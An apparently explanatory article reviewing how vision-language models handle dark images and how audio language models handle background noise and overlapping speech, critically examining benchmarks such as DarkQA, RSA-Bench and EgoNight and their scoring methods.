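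| 4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 | 12 |
| 5 | 9 | 1/512 | 15 | 8 |

At level five, the whole picture has to fit into the 16 values from 0 to 15, so rounding alone erases many faint differences.

This gives a dim image without extra noise. For a second, noisy version of each view, Park and colleagues build on the noise model of Wei and colleagues:

1. They undo the camera's processing (tone curve, gamma encoding, colour correction and white balance) to get back to approximate raw sensor values, with one colour per pixel.
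2. They divide the signal by a random factor between 100 and 300, draw a random photon count for each pixel, and multiply by the same factor again. This leaves the original brightness with the graininess of a very dark exposure.
3. They add read noise, which grows with the camera's gain and includes occasional large outliers, and then the horizontal stripes and rounding error from the same model.
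4. They process the raw values into an ordinary colour image again, reducing the exposure by 2 to 9 stops on the way.

Park and colleagues call the noise level-dependent, but in the order they list the steps, the factor of 100 to 300 comes from the same range at every level. A level-one image, with a quarter of the light, therefore gets the photon noise of an exposure with a hundredth of the light or less. A level-five image, with 1/512 of the light, gets less photon noise than a real exposure that dark would have. The mild levels are probably harder than real exposures of the same brightness, and the darkest level is probably easier. Most of the added difficulty from one level to the next comes from dimness and rounding.

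To check how realistic their simulated noise is, they took pairs of real photographs of the same indoor scenes in normal and low light, all from one type of Intel camera. They darkened each normal photograph by simulation and compared it with the real dark one. They measured the difference in noise with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 14.8 for simple darkening and 3.3 for the full model. The high figure for simple darkening makes sense, because a dimmed normal-light photograph has almost none of the grain in a real dark one.

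The images as a whole became only slightly more similar. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel-by-pixel similarity, rose from 25.39 to 26.06 dB, which means about 14% less squared error. This supports the noise model for one camera, but a pixel comparison does not show whether a vision model makes the same mistakes on both kinds of image.

### What models miss in the dark

DarkQA has roughly 9,400 questions, which a program generated from the object labels in the scenes. The questions ask what type of room it is, whether the room suits a purpose such as sleeping, whether an object is present, what colour it is, and which object is closest. The model picks from a short list of answers, and random guessing would be right 33.35% of the time.

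Park and colleagues tested GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. All of them lost accuracy as the images got darker, and they lost more on dim images with added noise than on images that were only dim. GPT-4o was the most accurate throughout. In the darkest condition, some of the open models scored lower than GPT-4 did when given only the text of the questions.

A single accuracy figure for dark images could easily hide a model's failure to detect objects, which might cause a household robot to drive into a chair. At level five, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B missed 89.36% of the objects that were present but wrongly reported only 4.96% of those that were absent. If half of the questions concern objects that are present, its accuracy is about 53%, slightly better than guessing. If only a fifth do, its accuracy rises to 78%, although its error rates are the same.

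The same model answered "living room" for 67.0% of rooms, although only 32.4% were living rooms. It answered "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions, and "black" was correct for 15.0%. The pixels are almost black, but the questions are about the object's colour, so a model that guesses grey for a sofa because sofas are often grey can score higher than one that reports the pixel colour. On average, the vision models fell below the text-only baseline on colour at levels four and five, and on room type at level five.

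### People did worse than GPT-4o

Park and colleagues also used OpenEQA, an existing set of open-ended questions about recorded walks through indoor scenes. They darkened the images, kept everything else the same, and had a language model grade the answers. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% on the original images to 72.4% at level two and 66.8% at level four. Human scores fell from 85.1% to 74.2% and then to 50.7%.

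Low light lowered GPT-4o's question-answering score less than it lowered people's. GPT-4o kept 89% of its original score, while people kept 60%, and on the darkest images tested it scored 16 points higher than they did. Park and colleagues rightly take these results as further evidence that low light harms question answering.

Part of the gap may come from the screen. At level four, white objects appear at 1/181 of the screen's full brightness. On a screen that reaches 300 candelas per square metre, that is less than 2, and reflections in a lit room can be brighter. Park and colleagues do not report the display or the room lighting. Neither affects a model, which works directly from the pixel values. Park and colleagues had to multiply the pixel values in some crops by up to 50 to make the darkest examples visible in print.

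People and models may also differ in how readily they guess. In a hypothetical test, a person and a model can each see the answers to 30% of the questions and could correctly guess 30% of the rest from what homes are usually like. If the person writes "too dark to tell" whenever she can't see the answer, she scores 30%. If the model guesses instead, it scores 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 51%. Park and colleagues report no text-only score for GPT-4o on these questions, so it is hard to tell how much of its 66.8% came from the images.

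The human scores come from only 32 scenes, but chance is unlikely to explain a 34-point fall. The comparison would be better if people could adjust the brightness and were told to guess when unsure.

### Finding a person at night

*SynDORBench* (Yee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the simpler ability to tell whether anyone is there. Its images show a single rendered person in a desert, a field or a ship wharf, at 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a simulated security camera and at different times of day. At 23 metres, an adult is about 75 pixels tall. The darkness comes from the rendered lighting. Unlike DarkQA, the paper does not describe adding sensor noise.

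They tested 16 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, and YOLO11x, a program that only detects objects. Besides accuracy, they report macro-F1, which balances missed people against false alarms separately for "person" and "no person" and then averages the two. These are the averages over the three distances for some of the models:

| Model | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night | Macro-F1 at night |
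|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0% | 86.3% | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 99.5% | 78.8% | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8% | 78.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5% | 64.3% | 0.58 |
| YOLO11x | 78.0% | 54.7% | 0.49 |

The accuracy figures are misleading because a program that always answered "yes" would score well. Every daytime picture seems to contain a visible person, so the program would score 100% by day. At night, Yee and colleagues count a person as present only if someone looking at the image could make them out. Judging by its scores, a very small model called SmolVLM2-500M answered "no" to almost every night image, and it was right for 8% of them at 5.4 metres, 17% at 10.8 metres and 33% at 23 metres. The other night images must contain a visible person, so always answering "yes" would be right for about 81% of them on average across the three distances.

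Only Gemma-3-4B beats this figure, and its low macro-F1 suggests it did so by answering "yes" nearly every time. Yee and colleagues treat 80% accuracy as the minimum for practical use, but at night a program could reach that without using the image.

Macro-F1 is a better guide. No model's night-time average reaches 0.8, though Gemma-3n-E4B reaches 0.81 at 23 metres. GPT-4o-mini made more errors than there were images without a visible person, so it must have missed at least a fifth of the visible people. This is the same kind of failure as the missed objects in DarkQA.

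The labels add some uncertainty. People judged 2,000 images, and Yee and colleagues trained a classifier on these judgements to label the rest. It was right about 90.5% of the time in validation. If it errs as often at 5.4 metres, there are about as many wrong labels at that distance as images without a visible person, which makes false alarms hard to measure. Label errors matter less for the overall fall from day to night, which is more than 20 points for most of the larger models.

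### Larger and newer models

Most of the models discussed so far are small or a few generations old. In *RoboStressBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1, on 7,183 tasks for robots. The whole scene is too dark in 521 of these tasks, and only part of it is too dark in another 319. An AI image editor altered 36% of the pictures, and the rest are real photographs.

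| Model | Score when the whole scene is dark | Score when part of it is dark |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.9% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 56.7% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 53.4% |

Larger models did better in the Qwen families but not in the InternVL family. The test doesn't show whether any of them handles darkness itself better, because Wu and colleagues give no scores for the same scenes in good light. When they compared some pictures before and after editing, the Qwen3.6 models' score fell from 64.3% to 40.1%, but that drop combines the effects of darkness, clutter, reflections and everything else they test.

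GPT-5.5's score of 42% also understates how much it can make out in a dark room. About 60% of all the tasks ask the model to point at something or draw a box around it. A box counts as correct only if the area it shares with the right box is at least 95% of the area the two cover together. Over the whole collection, 15.0% of GPT-5.5's boxes meet this requirement, but 80.3% would pass if the requirement were 50%, so the model generally finds the object but draws the edges loosely. Wu and colleagues also limited answers to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which may put models that reason before answering at a disadvantage.

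### Recorded darkness

For *EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a volunteer in Sofia walked through flats, shops and streets by day with a camera at eye level. The volunteer repeated the walk at night, watching the daytime video on a phone to match its pace, direction and actions. This produced 20 pairs of real videos. The researchers also rendered 50 pairs of indoor videos with identical camera movements, and selected 20 unpaired night videos from Oxford.

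Averaged over ten models, question-answering scores fell by 32.8% from day to night on the rendered videos and by 25.0% on the Sofia videos. It is unclear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the daytime score. A 25% fall from a daytime score of 40% could mean a nighttime score of either 15% or 30%.

Zhang and colleagues got clearer numbers from a second task, in which they showed a model a ten-second clip and asked it which of ten other clips showed the same place. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the first case below, all the clips were from daytime. In the second, the model had to match daytime clips with nighttime ones.

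| System | Rendered, day only | Rendered, day and night | Recorded, day only | Recorded, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 54.1% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.4% | 27.7% | 73.9% | 56.3% |
| Perception Encoder | 65.4% | 41.6% | 89.8% | 80.9% |
| DINOv2 | 45.7% | 28.7% | 84.5% | 74.5% |

The last two systems compare images without using language. All four systems kept a larger share of their daytime accuracy on the recorded clips than on the rendered ones. GPT-4.1 kept 91% on the recorded clips and 72% on the rendered ones. Rendered darkness may be harsher than a night in Sofia, where there are street lamps. The places may also matter, because a shop and a street are easier to tell apart than two rendered living rooms in any light.

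The models rank similarly on the rendered videos and the Sofia ones, with a correlation of 0.94 between their night-time scores on the two. But the ten models range from weak to strong, so differences in general ability alone would probably produce a high correlation. The result is therefore little evidence that a simulation can predict how much a given model's score will drop at night.

GPT-4.1 averaged 30.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.6% on the night-time questions, compared with 20.1% for InternVL3-8B, the best open model. Size alone did not help much, as Qwen2.5-VL scored 13.4% with 7 billion parameters and 19.0% with 72 billion. GPT-4.1 may have had a small advantage because it drafted the questions and answers, although people checked every one.

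Zhang and colleagues also sorted the videos by difficulty, and they conclude that scores decline from easy to hard. GPT-4.1's score did fall on the rendered videos, from 29.3% to 18.9%, but it hardly changed on the Sofia videos (32.0% and 31.7%) and rose by a point on the Oxford ones.

A model's descriptions can also score the same on word overlap in dim light while getting worse at naming important objects in the right order. In *Focus Where It Counts*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a model that describes scenes to people with low vision and is supposed to mention the most important objects first. They picked 50 dim photographs from each of their three test sets. On pictures from COCO, a widely used photo collection, BLEU-1, which measures how many words a description shares with the reference, was 0.52 for both the dim photographs and the full test set. The score for naming the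 important objects in the right order was 0.60 on the full set and 0.53 on the dim photographs. The dim photographs show different scenes from the rest, and 50 is a small sample, so the difference may not be due to the light alone.

### Brightening the image first

An obvious remedy is to enhance a dark image before the vision model processes it. Enhancement programs are often neural networks trained to turn dark photographs into ones that look well lit. They can bring the pixel values into the range that the vision model was trained on, but they can't recover light that never reached the sensor.

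When Park and colleagues used a program called DarkIR to brighten images before giving them to the vision models, accuracy rose clearly at darkness levels four and five but fell at levels one to three. It never reached the accuracy achieved on well-lit images. They suspect that such programs suit only certain degrees of darkness. Another likely reason is that the models could already use the moderately dark images, so the program's mistakes hurt accuracy more than the added brightness helped. A developer could enhance only images below a certain brightness, but would have to find the right threshold for each model and camera.

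Yee and colleagues found more consistent gains when they imitated a camera's night-vision mode, which brightens the image, removes noise and raises local contrast. Macro-F1 improved for 16 of the 18 systems. GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.58 to 0.68, and the highest score was 0.78. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the two best models on the unprocessed night images, fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

Wu and colleagues used a small Qwen model to identify what was wrong with an image and an AI image editor to correct it, and the same Qwen model then answered the question. This raised the model's score from 43.2% to 49.0% across all kinds of difficulty, but they give no separate figure for dark scenes. They also warn that the editor sometimes changed details the answer depended on. This is a particular risk in dark images, where the editor has to fill in whatever the noise has hidden.

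The alternative is to train the model on dark images. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 70% of their videos and tested it on the rest, and its score on real night footage rose from 16.4% to 25.6%. They also trained parts of the model separately. On object recognition, training only the part that processes images raised the score from 8.4% to 34.7%, and training only the part that produces language raised it to 35.9%. If the model had mainly learned to see better in the dark, training the language part should have helped much less. Some of the gain probably came from learning what sort of answers the test expects, and testing the trained model on the daytime videos would help to show how much.

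## How much do speech and audio models lose in background noise?

Recent audio language models lose very little accuracy when a voice is clearly stronger than the background noise, but a great deal when the noise is several times stronger than the voice. *Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba. Its word error rate (WER) was 2.2% on clean speech, 3.6% when the noise had the same power as the voice, and 20.4% when the noise had ten times the power of the voice. In RSA-Bench, another test from 2026, a version of the same model had a WER of 557% with four added sounds. The way testers make noisy recordings helps explain how the results can differ so much.

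### Adding noise to a clean recording

A digital recording is a list of numbers, usually between −1 and 1, that follow the air pressure at the microphone thousands of times a second. The power of a recording is the average of the squares of these numbers. A tester who wants a certain signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) proceeds as follows:

1. Measure the power of the clean speech, Pₛ, and of the noise, Pₙ.
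2. Calculate the factor g by which the noise has to grow or shrink.
3. Multiply every number in the noise recording by g and add the result to the speech.
4. Check that no number in the mixture is above 1 or below −1.

The factor is

g = √( Pₛ ÷ (Pₙ × 10^(SNR ÷ 10)) )

Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01, the noise has a power of 0.0025, and the tester wants an SNR of 5 dB. The noise then needs a power of 0.01 ÷ 10^0.5 ≈ 0.0032, and g is about 1.12. For −5 dB, g is about 3.6.

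If the speech peaks at 0.85 and the scaled noise peaks at 0.34, their sum can reach 1.19. Most audio files can't store that value, so the program cuts it off at 1. This clipping adds distortion that the tester did not plan. Multiplying the whole mixture by 0.8 avoids clipping and keeps the SNR the same, because the speech and the noise shrink by the same factor.

Pauses make SNR figures harder to compare. If someone talks for only half of a clip, the speech power averaged over the whole clip is half the average over the talking alone. For the same reported SNR, a tester who averages over the whole clip therefore adds noise that is 3 dB weaker than one who leaves out the pauses.

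### Echo, distance and telephone lines

In a room, the microphone picks up the voice directly and then again from the walls, the ceiling and the furniture. These reflections are called reverberation. To simulate them, a tester needs the room's impulse response, h, which is what a microphone in that room would record after one very short click. Every number in the speech recording s acts like a small click and sets off its own series of echoes, and the result y is the sum of them all:

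y[n] = h[0]·s[n] + h[1]·s[n−1] + h[2]·s[n−2] + ...

This operation is called convolution. In a room with a single echo, half as strong as the direct sound and two steps later, the sound 0.8, 0.4, 0, 0 becomes 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2. The echo fills the last two steps, which were silent. A real impulse response that lasts half a second has 8,000 numbers at the common rate of 16,000 per second.

Reverberation makes speech harder to recognize because the echo of a loud vowel covers the quieter consonant after it. Speaking louder doesn't help, because the echoes get louder too.

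A distant microphone makes both problems worse. The direct sound of a voice loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, while the noise in the room stays roughly the same. Moving a phone from 25 centimetres to 2 metres away doubles the distance three times, so a comfortable SNR of 20 dB falls to about 2 dB.

Traditional telephone lines carry only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. Much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies above that range, which is one reason people spell out their names on the phone. Many mobile phones also compress speech with a codec, a program that stores a voice using as little data as possible. Some codecs are designed around the human voice and handle other sounds less well. A tester simulating a phone call should therefore add echo first, then noise, and apply the codec last, because a real phone compresses the voice and the noise together.

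Researchers have tested speech recognisers on degraded audio for decades. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024), a robustness test for speech recognition, cites the Aurora framework for noisy speech from 2000 and the later REVERB challenge for reverberant speech, as well as Hendrycks and Dietterich's work on corrupted images. The newer tests of audio language models discussed below mix noise into recordings but do not describe adding echo or a telephone codec, so their results may overstate how well the models understand a speaker across the room or on a phone line.

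### Transcription at a known noise level

Yin and colleagues used SSEU-Bench, a test set that mixes one voice with one other sound at a set SNR. These are the word error rates of three audio language models:

| SNR | Qwen3-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | Fun-Audio-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 dB | 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| 5 dB | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 0 dB | 3.6% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
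| −5 dB | 7.0% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| −10 dB | 20.4% | 27.5% | 31.7% |

At 10 dB, Qwen3-Omni made only one or two extra errors per 1,000 words. Its errors doubled from 0 to −5 dB and almost tripled from −5 to −10 dB. A tester who used only noisy recordings above 0 dB would conclude that noise hardly matters, and would see little difference between Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, which are equally good on clean speech but not at −5 dB.

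Performance starts to fall quickly at a point that depends on the model and the task. In *SEE*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) place this point at about 10 dB for three other audio language models, based on the share of its clean accuracy that each model kept. Their tasks included transcription and questions about music and everyday sounds.

Speech can also make background sounds harder for models to recognize. When Yin and colleagues asked the models to name these sounds, Fun-Audio-Chat's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100% for finding the right sounds, was 36.3% without speech. Adding a voice with a tenth of the sounds' power lowered it to 21.3%. Qwen3-Omni fell from 44.4% to 39.8%. Equally weak noise had barely affected either model's transcripts, so a model that transcribes well in noise can still be poor at detecting a background sound, such as a smoke alarm, while someone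 is talking.

### RSA-Bench

For a much harsher test, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RSA-Bench*, added everyday sounds to clean recordings and gave them to 11 audio language models. The sounds come from four scenes:

- **Pasture:** cows, dogs, hens and sheep
- **Extreme weather:** rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes
- **Classroom:** a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking
- **Outdoors:** children playing, birds, a stream and footsteps on grass

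Each recording has a clean version and 16 noisy ones, with one to four sounds from each scene. There are six tasks. These are the results for the Flash version of Qwen3-Omni with outdoor sounds:

| Task | Clean | 1 sound | 2 sounds | 3 sounds | 4 sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (WER, lower is better) | 1.7% | 5.7% | 48.4% | 259.6% | 557.2% |
| Spoken arithmetic | 91% | 63% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
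| Following spoken instructions | 82.6% | 70.2% | 58.4% | 41.4% | 17.8% |
| Questions about a spoken passage | 81.0% | 80.8% | 81.0% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| Recognising emotion | 47.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% | 33.4% | 34.1% |
| Recognising the speaker's gender | 95.9% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 88.4% | 88.9% |

It is unclear how loud the added sounds were. Zhang and colleagues first define a scaling factor λ that gives each sound the same power as the speech. If the sounds are unrelated to one another, their powers add up, so K sounds have K times the power of the voice:

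SNR = −10 × log₁₀(K)

This gives 0 dB for one sound, −3 dB for two, −4.8 dB for three and −6 dB for four. But according to the paper, λ was fixed at 1 in the experiments. Taken literally, this means each sound was added at its recorded loudness, and the SNR could be almost anything. Quoting these results at a particular noise level therefore requires first checking which version the published code uses.

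With three sounds, where the SNR would be −4.8 dB, Qwen3-Omni's WER was 4.8% in the classroom, 10.6% in the pasture, 43.2% in extreme weather and 259.6% outdoors. Its WER on SSEU-Bench at −5 dB was 7.0%. Either the kind of sound matters enormously at equal power, or the scenes were not equally loud, and the scores don't show which.

All 11 models had their lowest WER in the classroom and their highest outdoors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that typing and similar noises leave gaps in which the speech is audible, and that the sound of children playing is especially harmful because it resembles voices. The first explanation is plausible even at equal power, because a cough with the same average power as ten seconds of speech is very loud but brief. The second has less support, because the outdoor scene also contains a stream, birds and footsteps, and comparing scenes can't separate the children's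 effect from that of the other sounds. If λ really was 1, WER may have been lowest in the classroom simply because those recordings were the quietest. Speech from other people is a harder problem still, and the next section covers it.

Clipping may have added to the damage. Adding four sounds, each as strong as the voice, gives a mixture with five times the power of the speech alone, and the program cuts off any sample values outside the range −1 to 1 instead of lowering the mixture's volume.

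### A word error rate of 557%

A WER of 557% means the model added many words that nobody spoke. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways this happened. Some models replied to the speech instead of transcribing it. Given a seven-word line about a fading lotus, one model explained the metaphor and got a WER of 229%. Others repeated a word, such as "works", until the transcript ended.

A few such transcripts can dominate the average. Suppose every sentence has 20 words, nine in ten transcripts have a WER of 40%, and the rest each repeat one word 1,000 times. The average WER is then about 540%. Stopping each transcript after 100 words would make the average much lower, even though the model would recognize the speech no better.

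So the 557% WER does not show that Qwen3-Omni understands speech in noise less well than other models. Qwen2-Audio, an older model, had a WER of 54.8% on the same recordings, but it got 4% of the sums right, compared with 5% for Qwen3-Omni, and did worse on the questions about spoken passages (62.3% against 73.5%). The runaway transcripts are a fault that users would notice, but testers should count them separately and either report the median WER or cap each transcript's WER at 100%.

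### Does noise harm reasoning more than hearing?

Zhang and colleagues argue that in background noise, models stay fairly resilient at perception but collapse at reasoning. They count transcription and recognizing gender and emotion as perception, and arithmetic, questions about passages and spoken instructions as reasoning.

The arithmetic scores can fall this far without any loss of reasoning, because one misheard digit makes the answer wrong. The question "what's 33.4 minus 32.56?", for example, contains seven digits and one operation. If a model recognizes each of these eight items correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it gets the whole question right only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time before doing any arithmetic. At 90% per item, this falls to 43%. A speaker's gender, by contrast, is audible in almost any fragment of a recording, and guessing is right about half the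 time.

The other tasks don't fit the distinction between perception and reasoning either. Transcription, supposedly a perception task, collapsed, while questions about a spoken passage, which are supposed to need reasoning, lost only 7.5 points with four sounds. The results fit better with a simpler explanation, that performance drops in proportion to how much of the recording the model has to recognize exactly.

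Two of the wrong answers in the paper show why mishearing needs to be separated from faulty reasoning. One model was asked for 660 minus 458 and worked out the area of a circle with a radius of 6 cm, so it had probably misheard the question. In the other case, the model wrote down 33.40 and 32.56 correctly but then got 0.83 instead of 0.84, so it hadn't misheard the numbers. A tester could ask each model to transcribe each question as well as answer it, then score only the questions it transcribed correctly. If accuracy on those still fell as the noise grew, that would be good evidence that noise impairs reasoning. The arithmetic test seems to have only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. That is small enough to establish the drop from 91% to 63% but too large to rank models that are a few points apart.

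The small loss on spoken passages may also understate the effect of noise. Two of the example questions are how long Luther's theses took to spread through Germany and whose English Bible translation Luther's Bible influenced. If the model receives these questions as text, as the examples suggest, it may know the answers without hearing the passage. Testing it without the audio would show how often this happens. Yin and colleagues also found little loss on 130 questions about the content of speech, where Qwen3-Omni's accuracy stayed near 75% at nearly all noise levels. Some of those recordings are minutes long, and if the noise was shorter than the speech, it covered only part of it.

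The scores for following instructions are also hard to interpret. SALMONN, one of the older models, had a WER of 509% with four outdoor sounds, but its score for following spoken instructions fell only from 58.4% to 54.6%. Either SALMONN could follow instructions that it could not transcribe, or the language model used as the grader gave it a fair number of points for answers that had little to do with the instructions.

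Voice agents, programs that carry out tasks in a spoken conversation, resemble the arithmetic test more than the gender test. To book an appointment, an agent may need a name, a date, a time, a phone number and a street. If it gets each detail right 98% of the time, it gets all five right about 90% of the time. If noise lowers its accuracy on each detail to 90%, it gets all five right only about 59% of the time. A good agent would notice some of its errors and ask the caller to repeat herself, which tests on single recordings can't measure. A tester therefore has to run whole conversations in noise and count how many end with the right booking and how many extra questions the caller had to answer.

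### GPT-4o-Audio in two tests

RSA-Bench reports a WER of 50% on clean speech for OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, by far the highest of the 11 models, but the prompt or output format is a more likely cause than poor speech recognition. The model may, for instance, have answered the speaker or added comments to its transcripts. It also has the best scores on clean spoken arithmetic (93%) and on questions about clean passages (86.6%), and it could not have solved 93% of the arithmetic problems if it had misrecognized every second word. Two Qwen models show the same pattern, with a WER of 23 to 24% on clean speech and scores of 88 to 89% on arithmetic. For these three models, WER is a poor measure of how well they recognize speech at any noise level.

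GPT-4o-Audio's score for recognising emotion fell from 30.6% to 0.2% with four outdoor sounds in the background. The grading instructions give zero points to answers such as "cannot decide", so the score may have fallen because the model declined to answer when it couldn't hear the tone of voice. Declining would be the right response in many uses.

*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for GPT-4o-Audio. The model compared two spoken answers to the same request and either picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers then added white noise, a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies. At an SNR of 1 dB, 73% of the model's ties stayed ties, and its other judgements stayed the same in 85% or 93% of cases, depending on the category. The researchers would expect 33% if the noise had drowned out the speech completely, and they conclude that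 the model is strongly resistant to noise.

The 33% figure is based on the assumption that a model that hears nothing picks at random among three options. But Manakul and colleagues found that the model tends to choose longer answers and the answer it hears first. Noise hides neither length nor order, so a model that relied on them would keep many of its judgements without understanding any of the speech. An unchanged judgement may also have been wrong from the start. Running the model twice on the same clean recordings would show how many judgements change even without noise.

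Both results could still be right. A model can choose the better of two long answers from the gist, but it has to catch every word to transcribe speech accurately. A steady hiss at 1 dB is also milder than four overlapping outdoor sounds, whatever their exact level. And the tests may have used different models, because the text of RSA-Bench lists GPT-4o-mini where some of its tables list GPT-4o-Audio.

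### Why noise removal can raise errors

The obvious remedy is to clean the recording before the model hears it. Zhang and colleagues tried four noise-removal programs on recordings with classroom sounds and gave the results to Qwen2-Audio, whose WER on clean speech was 3.5%:

| Noise removal | WER with 1 sound | WER with 4 sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Audio-Denoising | 5.6% | 30.6% |
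| DeepFilterNet | 7.7% | 32.6% |
| RNNoise | 7.7% | 36.5% |
| noisereduce | 12.9% | 55.7% |

All four made the transcripts worse, and with four sounds they at least doubled the errors. They produced a few small gains on other tasks. For example, DeepFilterNet raised the score on questions about a passage from 78.7% to 81.3% with one sound.

The program noisereduce shows how this can happen. It splits the recording into short moments and frequency bands, then estimates the average strength of the noise in each band, μ, and how much it varies, σ. It keeps only the parts whose strength is above μ + λσ, where λ sets how strict the filter is. If the noise in a band has an average strength of 10 and varies by 2, and λ is 1.5, the filter removes everything below 13. It would remove a soft "f" with a strength of 12 but keep a cough with a strength of 40. Such a filter works best on a constant hum,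 but the classroom scene consists largely of clicks and coughs.

More advanced programs make subtler mistakes, but they have the same basic problem. A filter can't recover speech that the noise has completely hidden. It can only make the remaining speech easier to use, and a model trained on a lot of noisy audio may already use it well. The filter also adds gaps and unnatural sounds that were rare in the model's training data. Some filters are also designed for people, who may prefer a smooth recording with a few missing consonants to a noisy one with all of them.

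Zhang and colleagues also conclude that traditional signal processing does more harm than newer neural networks. The program noisereduce was indeed the most harmful, but the least harmful for transcription was Audio-Denoising, which they describe as a traditional wavelet method in one place and a neural network in another. This inconsistency makes the comparison unreliable.

*SEE* similarly reports that standard noise removal helps audio language models only slightly and sometimes harms them. The two papers share several authors, so this is not independent confirmation. *SEE* proposes removing the noise inside the model instead of from the recording. The method compares the model's internal activity on clean requests with its activity on pure noise, then subtracts the patterns that occur only with the noise. The paper reports 6.7% better accuracy than with existing noise removal. However,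 the method needs samples of the noise in advance and access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

Removing noise can also reduce errors. Yin and colleagues used separators, which are programs that split a recording into speech and other sounds. For speech tasks, they gave the model an equal blend of the separated speech and the original recording, so anything the separator had wrongly deleted remained at half strength. With their own separator, Qwen3-Omni's WER fell from 7.0% to 6.0% at −5 dB and from 20.4% to 18.6% at −10 dB.

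These gains are well below what a perfect separator would achieve. Mixing pure speech with the original recording in equal parts would halve the noise amplitude, raising the SNR by 6 dB. A recording at −5 dB would then be at 1 dB, where Qwen3-Omni's WER is about 3.4%, by linear interpolation between its results at 0 and 5 dB. The real separator achieved less than a third of that improvement.

The choice of separator also matters. At −10 dB, Audio Flamingo 3 had a WER of 27.5% without separation. SE-Mamba, a speech-enhancement program, lowered it to 23.8%, and the team's own separator lowered it to 25.4%. SAM-Audio, which can generate sounds that were never in the recording, raised it to 28.7%. The team's separator helped less than SE-Mamba even though it scored slightly better on the usual measure of how cleanly a program separates sounds. Developers therefore can't choose a noise-removal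 program by that measure, and have to compare the model's errors with and without the program at each noise level. They should also test clean recordings, where the team's separator raised Qwen3-Omni's WER slightly, from 2.16% to 2.23%.

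## What happens when several people speak at once?

A program that separates speech from other sounds is little help when the other sound is a second voice. Both voices use the same frequencies, vary in loudness at about the same pace and consist of the same vowels and consonants. A second voice can also make the task unclear, which noise rarely does. A model transcribing one person in a noisy café should clearly write down that person's words, but when two people talk equally loudly, nothing in the recording shows whose words it should transcribe.

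The correct output depends on the use. The minutes of a meeting need everyone's words, with names. A dictation app should write down only its owner's words, and a smart speaker should respond only to the person addressing it. Suppose two people each say ten words at the same time, and a recogniser transcribes all twenty correctly. The transcript has a word error rate (WER) of 0% as minutes but 100% as dictation, because the other person's ten words count as insertions against the owner's ten. A tester has to choose the task first and then tell the model what it is.

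*CHiME-9 ECHI* (Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to make conversations easier to follow for people with hearing loss. Four people talk in cafeteria-style noise, which includes other voices, and each system receives clean samples of the participants' voices. The best systems made the speech clearly easier for listeners to understand than the organisers' own system did, but the automatic quality measures did not reflect how well listeners understood it.

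### Building a test with several voices

The main setting is the overlap ratio. Chen, Yoshioka and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous speech separation*, define it as

overlap ratio = length of overlapping speech ÷ total length of speech

If Anna speaks from second 0 to second 10 and Ben from second 8 to second 16, two of the 16 seconds overlap, or 12.5%. Other papers count differently. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) divides by the length of the whole recording, so four seconds of silence at the end would lower the figure to 10%. *Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) classifies whole utterances as overlapping or non-overlapping, so all of Anna's and Ben's words seem to count as overlapping. In NOTSOFAR-1, a set of real office meetings, people overlap about 30% of the time, but the overlapping utterances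 contain 75% of the words.

The relative loudness of two voices works like a signal-to-noise ratio, with the other voice as the noise. If Anna is 5 dB louder than Ben, the mixture is at +5 dB for Anna and −5 dB for Ben. The tester also chooses the number of talkers and how similar they sound. Two voices of similar pitch are harder to separate than a man's and a child's, because more of their energy falls into the same narrow frequency bands.

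The easiest test recordings to make are artificial mixtures. LibriMix, a 2020 dataset, combines audiobook sentences from LibriSpeech so that they overlap. In *BUT System Description for CHiME-9 MCoRec Challenge*, Klement, Polok and colleagues (2026) made 300,000 training mixtures in this style, with two to four people talking over one another from start to finish. People overlap much less in real meetings, where Chen and colleagues cite an average overlap of 10 to 15% between neighbouring utterances. They also point out that fully overlapping mixtures can't show whether a separation program damages speech when only one person is talking.

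The LibriCSS dataset is a compromise between recording a real meeting and simulating one. It contains LibriSpeech sentences played through loudspeakers in a real meeting room and recorded with seven microphones. Each ten-minute session has eight voices and a fixed overlap ratio between 0 and 40%. The echoes are real, but the voices come from people reading different books, who never react to each other.

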